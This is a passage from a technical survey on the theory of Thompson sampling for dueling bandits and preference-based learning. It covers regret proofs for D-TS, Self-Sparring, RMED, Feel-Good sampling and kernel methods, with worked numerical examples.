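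For a given challenger, the best p is r/g(z), capped at 1. Suppose β is 4 and the leader has two rivals. B is 0.1 behind with a margin of error of 0.3, and C is 0.5 behind with a margin of error of 0.6. Then r is 0.2, because B could be 0.2 better than the leader. The score in step 5 is 4.0 for B and 4.6 for C, so the algorithm always plays the leader against B. Now suppose more duels shrink the margins of error to 0.12 for B and 0.15 for C, with the same estimates. Then r is 0.02, and the algorithm plays the leader against B in 20% of rounds and against itself in the other 80%. The algorithm therefore moves gradually from exploration to a fixed choice and doesn't need a separate stopping rule.

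Kirschner and Krause's proof follows the same pattern as the earlier information-theoretic ones. The rival that sets the value of r has a regret estimate G(z) exactly equal to its margin of error √(β·v(z)), and v(z) is at most 3·I(z). So there is always a challenger whose squared regret estimate is at most 3β times the information it provides. The algorithm minimises the ratio, so it does at least as well, and after allowing for both arms the information ratio is at most 12β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret of both arms over T rounds is therefore at most of order

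√(T·β·(γ + log(1/δ))).

Here γ is the maximum information gain, the most that T duels can reveal about the function f. Since β grows roughly in proportion to γ, the bound is close to γ·√T. For linear utilities with d features, it is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. If the best arm leads every other arm by at least Δ, a second theorem gives regret of order d²·(log T)²/Δ.

The guarantee is worst-case rather than Bayesian. The learner must know a limit on the noise and a limit on the size of f, under a measure that penalises rough functions. Each round takes a number of steps proportional to the number of arms. An earlier general version needed the fourth power of that number, or 10^12 for 1,000 arms.

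Kirschner and Krause developed the method for measurements with an unknown bias that doesn't depend on the arm, such as readings from an instrument that recalibrates itself. Subtracting two measurements largely cancels this bias, so their experiments used numerical differences rather than wins and losses. When the bias drifted steadily in one test, the version that subtracts two measurements was the only method tested that avoided linear regret. The other methods included a variant of Thompson sampling whose assumptions the drift violated.

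The theorem assumes utilities and a known linear link, so it doesn't cover cyclic preferences or a misspecified link. It also excludes Wu and Liu's trap, since no utilities could make arm 1 barely beat opponents that arm 2 always beats. But the underlying rule is more general than the theorem. In the three-arm Borda example, the duel between arms 1 and 3 has an expected regret of 0.2625 and provides 0.063 nats of information, while duels between arms 1 and 2 have a regret of 0.075 and provide no information. The rule therefore plays arm 3 with probability 0.4 in the first round, while double posterior sampling never plays it.

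## Proofs of logarithmic regret for a fixed set of options

Some regret proofs for duels are worst-case rather than Bayesian, so they hold for every preference matrix in a class, such as all matrices with a Condorcet winner. On each matrix, regret grows in proportion to log T, where T is the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles it.

The multiple of log T depends on the matrix. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) derives the smallest multiple that a generally reliable algorithm can achieve. If the best arm beats each of nine others 60% of the time, and no other matchup is more lopsided, the minimum regret is about 22·log T, measured in win probability. That is 206 after 10,000 rounds and 309 after a million, while the K/4 bound for double posterior sampling allows 240 and 2,400. Logarithmic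 guarantees describe the long run, which can be more than a million rounds away when arms are close. If every margin is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the formula gives 31,000 after a million rounds, although a learner who never played the best arm would lose only 1,000.

### From one sampled arm to two

Relative Confidence Sampling, an early attempt that Zoghi and co-authors published in 2014, chooses the first arm by Thompson sampling and its opponent by upper confidence bounds. Wu and Liu note that it performed well in experiments but had no regret bound. Their D-TS (2016) chooses both arms by Thompson sampling, as does Self-Sparring, which Sui, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017).

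Self-Sparring is the simpler of the two. It keeps one Beta distribution for each arm, so ten arms need ten distributions instead of one for each of the 45 pairs. It fills each place in the duel by drawing a success rate for every arm and picking the arm with the highest rate. It then records a success for the winner and a failure for the loser, regardless of the arm each was compared with. An arm that duels itself gets one of each.

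These distributions are not true posteriors, because an arm's chance of winning depends on its opponent, and the opponents change as the algorithm learns. An arm that happens to be paired with weak opponents will therefore look too good for a while. Sui and colleagues argue that such errors correct themselves. Suppose the algorithm comes to favour an arm j that is not the best. Arm j then mostly duels itself, so its success rate settles at 1/2. The best arm, whenever it is chosen, mostly duels j and wins more than half the time, so its success rate rises above 1/2 and it replaces j as the favourite. Its own rate then settles at 1/2, and every other arm's rate settles below that.

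The claim about the rate of regret needs a further assumption, approximate linearity. For any arm a ranked above b, and b above c, it requires

q(a,c) − q(b,c) ≥ γ·[q(a,b) − 1/2]

for some constant γ > 0. In words, if a is better than b, this must also show in their results against weaker arms. The Bradley–Terry example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 satisfies it with γ = 0.65. Wu and Liu's trap, in which the Condorcet winner barely beats opponents that another arm always beats, violates it. Under this assumption, Sui and colleagues claim a regret of order K·log T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best two arms.

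Sui and colleagues' argument does not fully establish their claim. They show that the success rates have only one possible resting point, but the rates could still keep moving without ever settling there. They rule this out in a few lines that mostly assert the stability they need. The regret rate also applies only after some number of rounds that depends on the problem, and they leave bounding that number to future work.

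### D-TS step by step

D-TS gives each pair of arms its own posterior and aims for a Copeland winner, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. Wu and Liu specify the following steps for round t:

1. For each pair, count how often a has beaten b and b has beaten a. With a uniform prior, the posterior for q(a,b) is Beta(wins of a + 1, wins of b + 1).
2. Compute confidence bounds for each pair, a's observed win rate plus or minus √(α·log t/n), where n is the number of duels between the two and α is a constant above 1/2.
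3. For each arm, count the rivals that it could still plausibly beat, meaning those against which its upper bound exceeds 1/2. Keep only the arms with the highest count.
4. Draw a win probability for every pair from the posteriors. The first arm is the one, among those kept, that beats the most rivals in this draw. Break ties at random.
5. Make fresh draws for every other arm's chance of beating the first arm. The first arm's chance against itself is 1/2.
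6. Exclude any arm whose lower bound against the first arm exceeds 1/2. The challenger is the remaining arm with the highest fresh draw, which may be the first arm itself.
7. Run the duel and add one to the winner's count for that pair.

The challenger is therefore the arm that looks strongest against the first arm, whereas in double posterior sampling it is a second guess at which arm is best.

The exclusion in step 6 removes the strongest opponents, which matters when the Copeland winner loses to another option. In the earlier matrix of W, X, Y and Z, W is the Copeland winner but loses to Z 60% of the time. Without the exclusion, Z would almost always be W's challenger, and the algorithm would keep playing Z forever. With α = 0.51, around round 10,000, the exclusion takes effect once W and Z have had about 470 duels, and W can then duel itself.

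### One round with three arms

Suppose ten of the first 100 rounds paired an arm with itself, and arms A, B and C have these records at the start of round 101. The bounds use α = 0.51, the value in Wu and Liu's experiments.

| Pair | Record | Bounds on win probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 24 wins in 40 | 0.36 to 0.84 | Beta(25,17) |
| A against C | 27 wins in 30 | 0.62 to 1.18 | Beta(28,4) |
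| B against C | 14 wins in 20 | 0.36 to 1.04 | Beta(15,7) |

A could plausibly beat both of its rivals, and so could B, whose upper bound against A is 0.64. C's upper bound against A is 0.38, so C could plausibly beat only B, and step 3 rules it out as first arm.

Now suppose step 4 draws 0.47 for A against B, 0.85 for A against C and 0.66 for B against C. B beats two rivals in this draw and A beats one, so B becomes the first arm. This happens in about 10% of rounds with these records.

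Suppose the fresh draws for choosing the challenger are 0.62 for A against B and 0.29 for C against B. B against itself counts as 0.50. The lower bounds exclude no option, so A is the challenger because it has the highest value. If A wins the duel, the posterior for A against B becomes Beta(26,17).

Fresh draws are essential here. B beat both rivals in the step 4 draw, so reusing that draw would give every challenger less than 1/2, and B would duel itself. The same would happen whenever the first arm beats all its rivals in the draw. With fresh draws, B duels itself in only about 10% of the rounds in which it is the first arm. A, which has the better record, duels itself in about 89% of the rounds in which it is the first arm.

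### Three kinds of wasted duel

Wu and Liu's regret, measured in shares of rivals beaten, cannot exceed 1 per round, so they only need to limit the number of duels that include an arm other than a Copeland winner. Write d(q) for the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability q and a fair coin,

d(q) = q·ln(2q) + (1 − q)·ln(2(1 − q)).

For a 60–40 matchup, d is 0.0201 nats.

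**The challenger is weaker than the first arm.** A weaker arm becomes the challenger only if its fresh draw exceeds 1/2, because the first arm's own value is 1/2. After n duels between the two, the probability of such a draw is roughly e^(−n·d). Once n reaches log T/d, this probability is below 1/T, so the remaining rounds add at most about one more duel. Allowing for misleading early results, the expected number of these duels is at most (1 + ε)·log T/d plus a constant of order 1/ε², for any small ε > 0. For a 60–40 matchup and 10,000 rounds, the main term is about 460 duels. This step relies on Thompson sampling alone, and it is slightly easier than the usual proof for numerical rewards because the value to beat is known exactly.

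**The challenger is stronger than the first arm.** In this case only the lower confidence bound limits the number of duels, because sampling favors strong challengers. If the challenger's margin is Δ, then after 4α·log T/Δ² duels the confidence interval is narrower than Δ. If the interval contains the true probability, its lower end is then above 1/2, and step 6 excludes the challenger. With α above 1/2, the expected number of rounds in which the interval misses the true probability stays bounded as T grows. In a 60–40 matchup, 4α·log T/Δ² comes to about 1,880 duels in 10,000 rounds.

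**A losing arm duels itself.** To bound the number of these duels, Wu and Liu combine the confidence bounds with sampling. With high probability, a Copeland winner's count of plausible wins in step 3 is at least its true number of wins. A losing arm can then pass step 3 only if it has more plausible wins than true ones. This means the confidence bounds have not yet established that some arm k beats it, although k truly does, so step 6 does not exclude k. The losing arm duels itself only if k's fresh draw falls below 1/2.

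Let x be the probability that k's draw exceeds 1/2. The losing arm duels itself at most (1 − x)/x times as often as it duels k. For B in the three-arm example, with A as k, x is 0.89 and the ratio is 0.12. Each further duel with k tends to push x closer to 1, so the ratio shrinks exponentially. The expected number of times a losing arm duels itself is therefore of order K, however large T is. But the constant can be large, because it includes a term of order 1/Δ⁴, which is 10,000 when the margin Δ is 0.1.

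Adding these bounds over all pairs gives a regret bound of order K²·log T for any Copeland problem without ties. Wu and Liu believed this was the first regret bound for Thompson sampling in duels. If two arms tie, 1/Δ² is infinite and the bound is meaningless, so the theorem excludes the matrix of W, X, Y and Z, in which X and Y tie. Even without ties, the bound can be weak. With ten arms and every matchup 60–40, its log T terms alone exceed the number of rounds until about round 135,000.

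### From K² to K

The K² arises because the proof allows on the order of log T duels for every pair. Wu and Liu reduce this by applying their result a second time, a step they call back substitution.

Fix a losing arm i as the first arm. Choosing its challenger is then an ordinary bandit problem, in which the options are the challengers and the success rates are their chances of beating i. In n rounds of such a problem, Thompson sampling picks each inferior option only about log n times. The relevant n is not T but the number of rounds in which i comes first, which the earlier result already limits to order K·log T. Each inferior challenger therefore faces i only about

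log(K·log T) = log K + log log T

times. If there is a Condorcet winner, only the strongest challenger of each losing arm still needs a number of duels proportional to log T, and the total regret becomes of order

K·log T + K²·log log T.

This step relies on sampling. The distribution of a posterior draw depends only on past results, so the chance of choosing a particular challenger for i doesn't change while i is not played. The same argument would not work for an upper-confidence-bound rule, because its bonus contains log t and keeps growing even when i is not played.

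The refinement needs a second no-tie condition. With a Condorcet winner, each losing arm must have a single strongest opponent, meaning the arm that beats it most often. The ten arms with 60–40 matchups fail this condition because the lower-ranked ones lose equally often to several others. If the Copeland winner itself loses to L arms, the condition applies to each losing arm's (L + 1)th strongest opponent, and the bound keeps a log T term for L + 1 challengers to each losing arm.

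For ten arms and a million rounds, K²·log T is 1,382 and the refined expression is 401, ignoring constants. The lower-order term, K²·log log T, contributes 263 of the 401 and remains the larger of the expression's two terms until about 3 × 10^15 rounds. The theorem also has a term of order K³ that doesn't grow with T.

When there are several Copeland winners, D-TS breaks ties between them at random and has to test the challengers of each, so the leading term grows with the number of winners. Wu and Liu's variant D-TS+ instead breaks ties in step 4 by using the sampled matrix to estimate the regret from comparing each tied arm with all the others until the results are clear. It picks the arm with the lowest estimate. The same theorem covers D-TS+. Wu and Liu conjecture that D-TS+ settles on one winner and so avoids the extra regret, but they have not proved it.

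### How much of this is about Thompson sampling?

The proof for D-TS relies on both sampling and confidence bounds. Sampling limits the duels with weaker challengers and makes back substitution possible. Only the confidence bounds limit the duels with stronger challengers, and without step 3, a losing arm in first place might have no eligible challenger that beats it. Deleting steps 3 and 6 would therefore invalidate the proof, and the trap with narrow margins shows that it could also make the algorithm much slower.

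The confidence bounds also account for most of the constant. In a 60–40 matchup, they contribute 204·log T duels and sampling contributes 50·log T. Wu and Liu acknowledge that their analysis relies heavily on these bounds and that the result is probably loose. In their experiments, the elimination in step 3 seldom took effect under practical settings. This suggests that sampling is mainly responsible for the algorithm's performance in practice, but does not prove that sampling alone would be enough.

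The theorem has one clear advantage over the Bayesian bound, in that it doesn't require the prior to be correct. D-TS uses a prior that treats the pairs as independent, under which ten arms rarely have a Condorcet winner. The guarantee still holds for every preference matrix that has a Condorcet winner and satisfies the no-tie conditions.

### The lower bound

Komiyama and colleagues consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. This condition excludes algorithms that do well on one matrix by ignoring others.

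For any losing arm i, consider a second matrix in which i wins with probability slightly above 1/2 against each arm that beats it in the true matrix, and nothing else changes. In the second matrix i is the Condorcet winner, so the algorithm must soon play it against itself nearly all the time, whereas in the true matrix it must rarely do so. The algorithm must therefore use the duel results to distinguish the two matrices with an error probability of roughly 1/T, which takes about log T nats of evidence. Duels of i with itself provide no evidence, while a duel between i and an arm j that beats it provides about d(q(i,j)) nats, so ruling out i using only j takes log T/d(q(i,j)) duels.

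Each of these duels adds the average shortfall of i and j to the regret. If a* is the Condorcet winner, the cheapest way to rule out i costs

min over j of [q(a*,i) − ½ + q(a*,j) − ½] / (2·d(q(i,j))) · log T,

where j ranges over the arms that beat i. The lower bound is the sum of these costs over all losing arms. It would be the same if the algorithm knew that the arms had a total order.

Dueling an arm against a* usually rules it out with the least regret, because a* adds no shortfall of its own. If the arm loses to a* by a small margin Δ, ruling it out this way adds about log T/(4Δ) to the regret. But Komiyama and colleagues give a four-arm example in which a* is a poor choice of opponent. Arm 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time, while arm 2 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 4 and arm 4 beats arm 2, each 90% of the time. Ruling out arm 2 by duels with arm 1 adds 2.48·log T to the regret.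 Using arm 4 instead adds 0.27·log T, because each duel gives eighteen times as much information.

For two arms, one of which wins 70% of the duels, the lower bound is 1.2·log T. Double posterior sampling had a smaller regret in the earlier calculation, about 0.59·ln T, because the learner knew in advance that the better arm would win exactly 70% of the time. She only had to distinguish 70% from 30%, which takes about a quarter as many duels as distinguishing 70% from 50%. An algorithm that must work for every margin cannot be designed around a known margin.

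### Algorithms that attain it

RMED (Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence) uses the lower bound to decide which arms to duel. It measures the evidence that an arm is not the Condorcet winner by taking each opponent that has won at least half of their duels, multiplying the number of those duels by d of the observed win rate, and summing the results. An arm remains a candidate if its total exceeds the lowest total by no more than log t plus a term that depends on K. In the three-arm example, the totals are 0 for A, 0.8 for B and 12.7 for C, and the threshold is about 5.5, so RMED would keep A and B. It goes through the candidates in turn and normally plays each against the apparent winner, so in this example it would play A against itself and B against A.

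RMED resembles Thompson sampling. Komiyama and colleagues interpret e^(−total) as the likelihood that an arm is the winner, so RMED keeps testing an arm until this likelihood falls to about 1/t. A posterior sampler would choose such arms with a similar frequency but at random, whereas RMED follows a fixed schedule, which makes it easier to analyse.

The basic version, RMED1, attains the lower bound exactly in the limit whenever comparing each losing arm with the apparent winner rules that arm out with the least regret. This condition holds for all arms in Komiyama and colleagues' matrix of six search-engine rankers. In subsets of 16 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, always using the winner as the opponent added less than 1.2% to the regret on average. But in the cyclic example, RMED1's regret is about nine times the minimum. A second version, RMED2FH, first compares every pair a few times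 (eight times each for a million rounds, with the paper's usual settings), estimates which opponent rules out each arm with the least regret, and then mostly uses that opponent. It attains the lower bound on every matrix with a Condorcet winner, but T must be specified in advance. A third version, RMED2, doesn't require T but has no proof of optimality.

Wu and Liu credit a 2016 paper by Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa with a lower bound for Copeland winners and an algorithm that matches it, CW-RMED. They also credit it with ECW-RMED, a version that needs less computation.

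D-TS has the right order in T, but its proven constant is higher than the minimum. If the Condorcet winner beats every other arm 60% of the time and is the strongest opponent of each, the leading term of Wu and Liu's bound allows about five times as many duels as the minimum. Part of this gap may come from the proof, but in the cyclic example the algorithm itself is suboptimal. Whenever D-TS picks arm 1 first, it chooses the challenger using only each arm's record against arm 1, so it needs about log T/0.0201 duels between arm 1 and each challenger, even those that other results have already ruled out as the winner.

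### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved the theory of duels more than the theory of Thompson sampling. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) returns to the older plan of finding the best arm first and then playing it against itself. Its algorithm divides the arms into blocks that double in size, holds a knockout tournament in each and matches each block's winner against the current champion. Only the tests involving the Condorcet winner need to be correct, so preferences among the other arms may form cycles. Wang and Ding count every round as a full loss unless the Condorcet winner duels itself. By this measure, their regret is of order K·log T/Δ², plus smaller terms, where Δ is the smallest margin between any two arms.

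This matches the order in K and T of earlier specialised algorithms, but the dependence on Δ is worse. Two losing arms that nearly tie can delay the tournament for a long time, even though their order is irrelevant. In Wang and Ding's simulations, the number of comparisons needed to identify the winner rose about 4.6-fold each time Δ was halved with the winner's margin held fixed. A learner who knows a lower bound on the winner's margin can avoid this delay by capping the length of each test.

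The clearer gains are in weak regret, which is zero whenever the winner is in the duel, and in identifying the winner. In 2025, Ma and co-authors obtained bounds of order K·log K for both, assuming a total order. Wang and Ding reduce these bounds to order K without that assumption, for a fixed Δ. In their simulations with T known in advance, the new method had lower strong regret than every other algorithm they tested, but they did not test D-TS or RMED. Their literature review lists no proof of logarithmic regret for Thompson sampling more recent than those for D-TS and Self-Sparring.

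## Proofs for large sets of options and for reinforcement learning

The K/4 bound for double posterior sampling and the guarantee for D-TS both grow with the number of arms, K. When there are many arms, or new ones in every round, proofs usually rely on the linear model, in which an arm with feature vector x has utility θ·x for unknown weights θ. Under this model, a standard proof for numerical rewards bounds the regret in terms of the number of features, d, but the same proof fails for duels.

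### Why the proof for linear bandits fails

The proof keeps a record of what the learner has measured. After each pull it adds the matrix xxᵀ to a running total V, which starts as the identity matrix. The learner's uncertainty about an arm's utility is then roughly proportional to

w(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

and the regret of a round is at most a multiple of w for the arm pulled. Each pull makes V larger in the direction of x, so the same arm is less uncertain next time. If no vector is longer than 1, the squares of w add up to at most 2d·ln(1 + T/d) over T rounds. With five features and 10,000 rounds, that is 76. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of w itself is at most √(76·10,000), or about 870.

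The outcome of a duel between x₁ and x₂ depends only on x₁ − x₂, so the duel adds (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ to V. The regret, however, depends on x₁ and x₂ themselves. Suppose the learner keeps comparing (1, 0) with (1, 0.1). The difference is (0, −0.1), so each duel adds 0.01 to the second diagonal entry of V. After 1,000 duels that entry has risen from 1 to 11, while the first is still 1. The squares of w for the two arms, summed over those duels, come to about 2,002. If the learner had instead pulled (1, 0) 1,000 times and seen its rewards, the sum would be about 7.5.

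Novoseller and colleagues found this problem in preference-based reinforcement learning. They consider a deterministic environment. For regret to grow slowly, both policies must eventually be the best one in nearly every comparison. The two episodes are then identical, so their difference is zero and V stops growing, which makes the bound worse as the learner plays better.

In their setting the sum grows in proportion to T for any learner, for a simpler reason. Every episode of h steps visits h state-action pairs, so the entries of each difference add up to zero, and comparisons can't be used to tell whether all the rewards are higher by the same amount. This uncertainty doesn't affect the choice of policy, and measuring features relative to some fixed episode removes it from the sum. But the sum can still be far too large. If only about ln t of the first t duels compare different options,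 a typical squared w is about 1/ln t. Over a million rounds these terms add up to more than 70,000, compared with about 14 if every round were informative.

### The error that duels can reduce

A proof for duels has to express regret in terms of the difference between the two arms played, because the uncertainty about that difference shrinks. This takes only a few lines for double posterior sampling with exact draws and a correct prior.

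Let θ̂ be the draw that selects the first arm, A, and let B be the arm selected by a second, independent draw. Given the history, the pair (θ̂, A) has the same distribution as the true weights and the true best arm, (θ, A*). The expected utility of the best arm is therefore E[θ̂·x_A]. The arm B is independent of both θ and θ̂, so its expected utility is E[θ·x_B] = E[θ̂·x_B]. The expected regret of the round is the difference, E[θ̂·(x_A − x_B)]. Finally, A and B have the same distribution and are independent of θ, so E[θ·(x_A − x_B)] is zero and we can subtract it:

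regret = E[(θ̂ − θ)·(x_A − x_B)].

This is the error in the draw's prediction of how far A leads B. The calculation doesn't require a particular link function or a limit on the number of arms. It does require a bound on the size of the error, which the kernel analysis below provides.

### Feel-Good Thompson sampling

That calculation averages over the prior, so it allows high regret on problems that are unlikely under the prior. For a fixed θ, the draws may underestimate the best arm, and the learner may then neglect that arm for a long time. Zhang, who gave the earlier counterexample to worst-case guarantees, proposed Feel-Good Thompson sampling, which gives extra weight to hypotheses under which some arm is very good.

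Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, adapted it to contextual duels. In each round the learner sees a prompt and a set of arms, both of which may be new. This rules out D-TS, which counts wins for each pair. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, feature vectors have length at most 1, and θ has length at most R. When the learner chooses the first arm, its altered posterior gives each hypothesis θ′ a weight proportional to

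prior(θ′) · likelihood(θ′)^η · exp(μ·Σ max_a θ′·(x_a − x_B)).

The sum runs over past rounds, and x_B is the second arm in that round's duel. The exponent η is 1/4, so each result counts as a quarter of a duel. The size of the bonus is μ = 1/(10·e^R·√T), so the learner must know R and T. The posterior for the second arm has the same form, with x_A in place of x_B.

The bonus is tiny in any single round, but it compounds. With R = 1 and T = 10,000, μ is 0.00037. Suppose that in every round, one hypothesis predicts a lead over past opponents that is one unit of utility larger than another hypothesis predicts. The bonus increases the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second by 0.037% after one round, and by a factor of about 40 after 10,000 rounds.

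The proof writes the regret of arm A as a prediction error minus a term for optimism:

- The prediction error is (θ̂ − θ)·(x_A − x_B), as in the Bayesian calculation.
- The optimism is the lead over B that the draw promises for its best arm, minus the lead that the true best arm really has.

Suppose the draw gives A a lead of 1.2 over B, the true lead is 0.4, and the best arm truly leads B by 0.9. The prediction error is then 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, the optimism is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and the regret of A is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Under a correct prior the optimism averages to zero, so the Bayesian calculation didn't need a bonus. For a fixed θ it can be negative, and the bonus limits how negative it gets.

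Zhang's original bonus rewards the utility of the best arm alone. If Li and colleagues had used it unchanged, the regret formula would have contained a cross term, (θ̂ − θ)·x_B, which is an error in one arm's absolute utility. Duels don't measure absolute utilities, so Li and colleagues subtract the opponent's utility inside the bonus, which removes the cross term.

But the optimism now depends on an arm from the current duel. The proof has to compare it with an average over hypotheses drawn independently of both arms, because that is how a new result changes the posterior weights. The optimism can be written in terms of θ̂ and B alone, since A enters only as the arm that maximises θ̂·x. A separate draw selected B, so θ̂ and B are independent given the history, and replacing θ̂ with a fresh draw leaves the expected optimism unchanged. This step would fail for an algorithm that picked B to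 be informative against A.

The prediction error does contain A, which θ̂ itself selected. Here the proof pays a price for independence. For any c > 0 and a fresh draw θ′,

E[prediction error] ≤ c·d + (1/4c)·E[((θ′ − θ)·(x_A − x_B))²].

The likelihood keeps the squared error small, because hypotheses that predict duels badly lose weight. Adding up the rounds leaves one term proportional to 1/μ and another proportional to μ·T, and setting μ to order 1/√T balances them. The expected regret in utility is then of order

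d·√T,

up to logarithmic factors, for every θ of length at most R. Li and colleagues also prove that when the arms fill the unit ball, every algorithm has regret of order d√T or more for some θ.

The stated order omits a factor of 10·e^R. With five features, R = 1 and a uniform prior, the full bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first million rounds. With R = 5, it does so for about the first 260 million. The lower bound does not contain this factor, so the two theorems do not establish whether it is necessary.

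If each round offers only K arms, some confidence-bound methods have regret of order √(d·T·log K), which is lower when K is much smaller than 2^d. Feel-Good sampling has the advantage of working directly with infinitely many arms. The learner only needs to find the best arm under each draw, whereas other methods maintain a set of promising arms or perturb the estimate for every arm. Drawing from the altered posterior is harder. Li and colleagues suggest Langevin Monte Carlo, which repeatedly moves θ′ towards higher posterior weight and adds noise, but their theorem assumes exact draws. They also leave open whether sampling without the bonus would have a similar guarantee.

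### Kernels and the choice of opponent

When utility is not linear in known features, one can assume only that similar arms have similar utilities. A kernel k(x, x′) expresses this as a covariance between the utilities of x and x′. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) uses kernels for duels with a logistic link. It assumes that the utility function u has norm at most R, where the norm is larger for rougher functions.

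For duels they need covariances between differences of utility. The dueling kernel provides them:

k_Δ((a,b), (c,d)) = k(a,c) + k(b,d) − k(a,d) − k(b,c).

If two arms each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.9, their difference has variance 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. The learner already knows that these arms are nearly equal, however uncertain it is about their values. An arm's difference from itself has variance zero.

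In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. It fits the utility differences to all past results by logistic regression, with a penalty on rough functions.
2. It forms a Gaussian distribution around this fit. The covariances come from the dueling kernel, less what past duels have revealed.
3. It multiplies the standard deviations by a factor β and makes two independent draws.
4. For each draw, it picks the arm with the largest lead over some fixed opponent, called the anchor. It then plays the two chosen arms against each other.

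The choice of anchor doesn't affect which arm scores highest. Lazzaro and colleagues prove that every draw from this Gaussian has the form ũ(a) − ũ(b) for a single function ũ, so changing the anchor from b to c shifts every arm's score by the same amount, ũ(b) − ũ(c). The learner can therefore search over single arms rather than pairs.

Upper confidence bounds lack this property because the bonus depends on the pair. Suppose arms A and B have equal estimates, and the learner has often compared A with X and B with Y, but rarely A with Y or B with X. B then has a larger bonus than A against X, so it ranks first, and the order reverses against Y. In D-TS, the ranking also depends on the opponent, because the algorithm draws a separate win probability for every pair.

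The proof, too, relies mainly on the fact that the choice of anchor does not matter. Because the algorithm may use any anchor, the proof can treat each arm's actual opponent as its anchor. The analysis then depends only on σ(A,B), the uncertainty about the difference between the two arms in the duel.

An arm is saturated if its true shortfall is larger than the remaining uncertainty about it relative to the opponent. The widened draw overestimates the best arm with probability at least 1/(4e√π), or about 5%. When it does, and no other arm's draw is unusually far from the truth, the learner plays an unsaturated arm. On average, σ(A,B) is therefore at least about 5% of the smallest uncertainty among unsaturated arms, so the proof can bound the regret of a round by a multiple of β·σ(A,B). The argument treats the opponent as fixed while the other arm varies, so it too requires two independent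 draws.

The uncertainties σ(A,B) shrink as duels accumulate, and their sum over T rounds is of order √(γT), where γ is the maximum information gain. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is of order

β·√(γ·T), where β = 4R + 2·√(2κ·(γ + ln(1/δ))/λ).

Here λ is the strength of the regression penalty, and κ is the inverse of the link's smallest slope. Since β grows like √γ, the bound is of order γ√T. This matches the guarantee Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 for Thompson sampling with numerical rewards. The dueling kernel's eigenvalues are exactly twice those of the original kernel, so γ grows at the same rate for both.

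The match is in growth with T and leaves out two factors, κ and one that depends on the dimension d of the space of arms. For continuous sets of arms, the proof restricts each round to a grid whose number of points is exponential in d. Controlling the draws at every grid point adds a factor of order √(d·log T), which the published rate includes in its logarithmic terms. For linear utilities, γ is of order d·log T, so the regret bound is of order d^(3/2)·√T, compared with d√T for Feel-Good sampling.

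The widening is also drastic. With R = 2.5, λ = 1, κ = 150, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, β is about 135. No two utilities in this problem differ by more than 5, but the draws for arms that the learner has hardly compared differ by a hundred or more, so the algorithm in the theorem chooses almost at random at first.

### Rival kernel methods

Lazzaro and colleagues compare their result with three other methods for the same problem. POP-BO, by Xu and co-authors, is an optimistic method that reuses one of the previous round's arms as an opponent. MaxMinLCB, by Pásztor and co-authors, chooses the pair through a game between a leader and a follower. MR-LPF, by Kayal and co-authors, selects duels in batches, which allows tighter confidence bounds. The last column of the table applies each bound to a one-dimensional problem with a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, a common choice for moderately smooth functions.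 In this case, γ grows like T^(1/6).

| Method | Regret bound, without logarithms | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | (γT)^(3/4) | T^0.88 |
| MaxMinLCB | γ√T | T^0.67 |
| Thompson sampling | γ√T | T^0.67 |
| MR-LPF | √(γT) | T^0.58 |

Thompson sampling therefore doesn't have the best guarantee. In d dimensions, γ grows like T^(d/(5+d)) for this kernel, so the bound γ√T is sublinear only when d < 5. The bound for MR-LPF is sublinear in any dimension, but the learner must choose a batch of duels before seeing all the results.

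The confidence bound behind β also completes the earlier calculation for exact posterior draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true difference between any two arms lies within β·σ of the fitted one. Given the history, an exact posterior draw has the same distribution as the truth, so it lies within the same limits with the same average probability. When both lie within these limits, the prediction error is at most 2β·σ(A,B). For d features and a correct prior over vectors of length at most R, double posterior sampling therefore has Bayesian regret of order κ·d·√T, up to logarithmic factors. It does not need the bonus, widened draws or grid used to obtain a guarantee for every fixed problem.

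### Posteriors over value functions

In reinforcement learning, the options are policies and the learner compares whole episodes. Dueling Posterior Sampling keeps a separate reward for every state-action pair, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Feng and Fu (2025) instead keep a posterior over value functions in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*.

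A value function f predicts, for each step h, state s and action a, the total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. It also implies a reward for the step itself. By the Bellman equation, this reward is f_h(s,a) minus the expected value of the best action in the next state. If f gives an action a value of 7 and the next state is worth 5 on average, the action's own reward must be 2. Adding up these implied rewards gives f's total for an episode, r_f. After a set of comparisons, the posterior weight of f is proportional to

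prior(f) · Π σ(r_f(winner) − r_f(loser)).

Feng and Fu assume that the class of candidate functions contains the true one. They also assume completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation with the true rewards to any candidate for the next step gives a candidate for the current step.

They measure the complexity of the class by its Bellman eluder dimension. The Bellman residual of f is the amount by which f violates the Bellman equation under the true rewards and transitions. The dimension is defined using sequences of distributions over state-action pairs, such as those that successive policies produce. A distribution depends on the earlier ones at accuracy ε if every residual whose squared averages over the earlier distributions add up to at most ε² also has an average of at most ε over the new one. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no distribution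 depends on its predecessors, at some fixed accuracy of ε or coarser.

In effect, the dimension counts how many times a function can fit all the old data and still be wrong about the new data. Suppose the functions are unrestricted tables over 50 state-action pairs, and each distribution puts all its weight on one pair. A small residual on one pair doesn't limit the residuals on the other 49, but it does mean the residual will be small when the learner visits that pair again. The dimension is therefore at most 50, however many episodes the learner runs.

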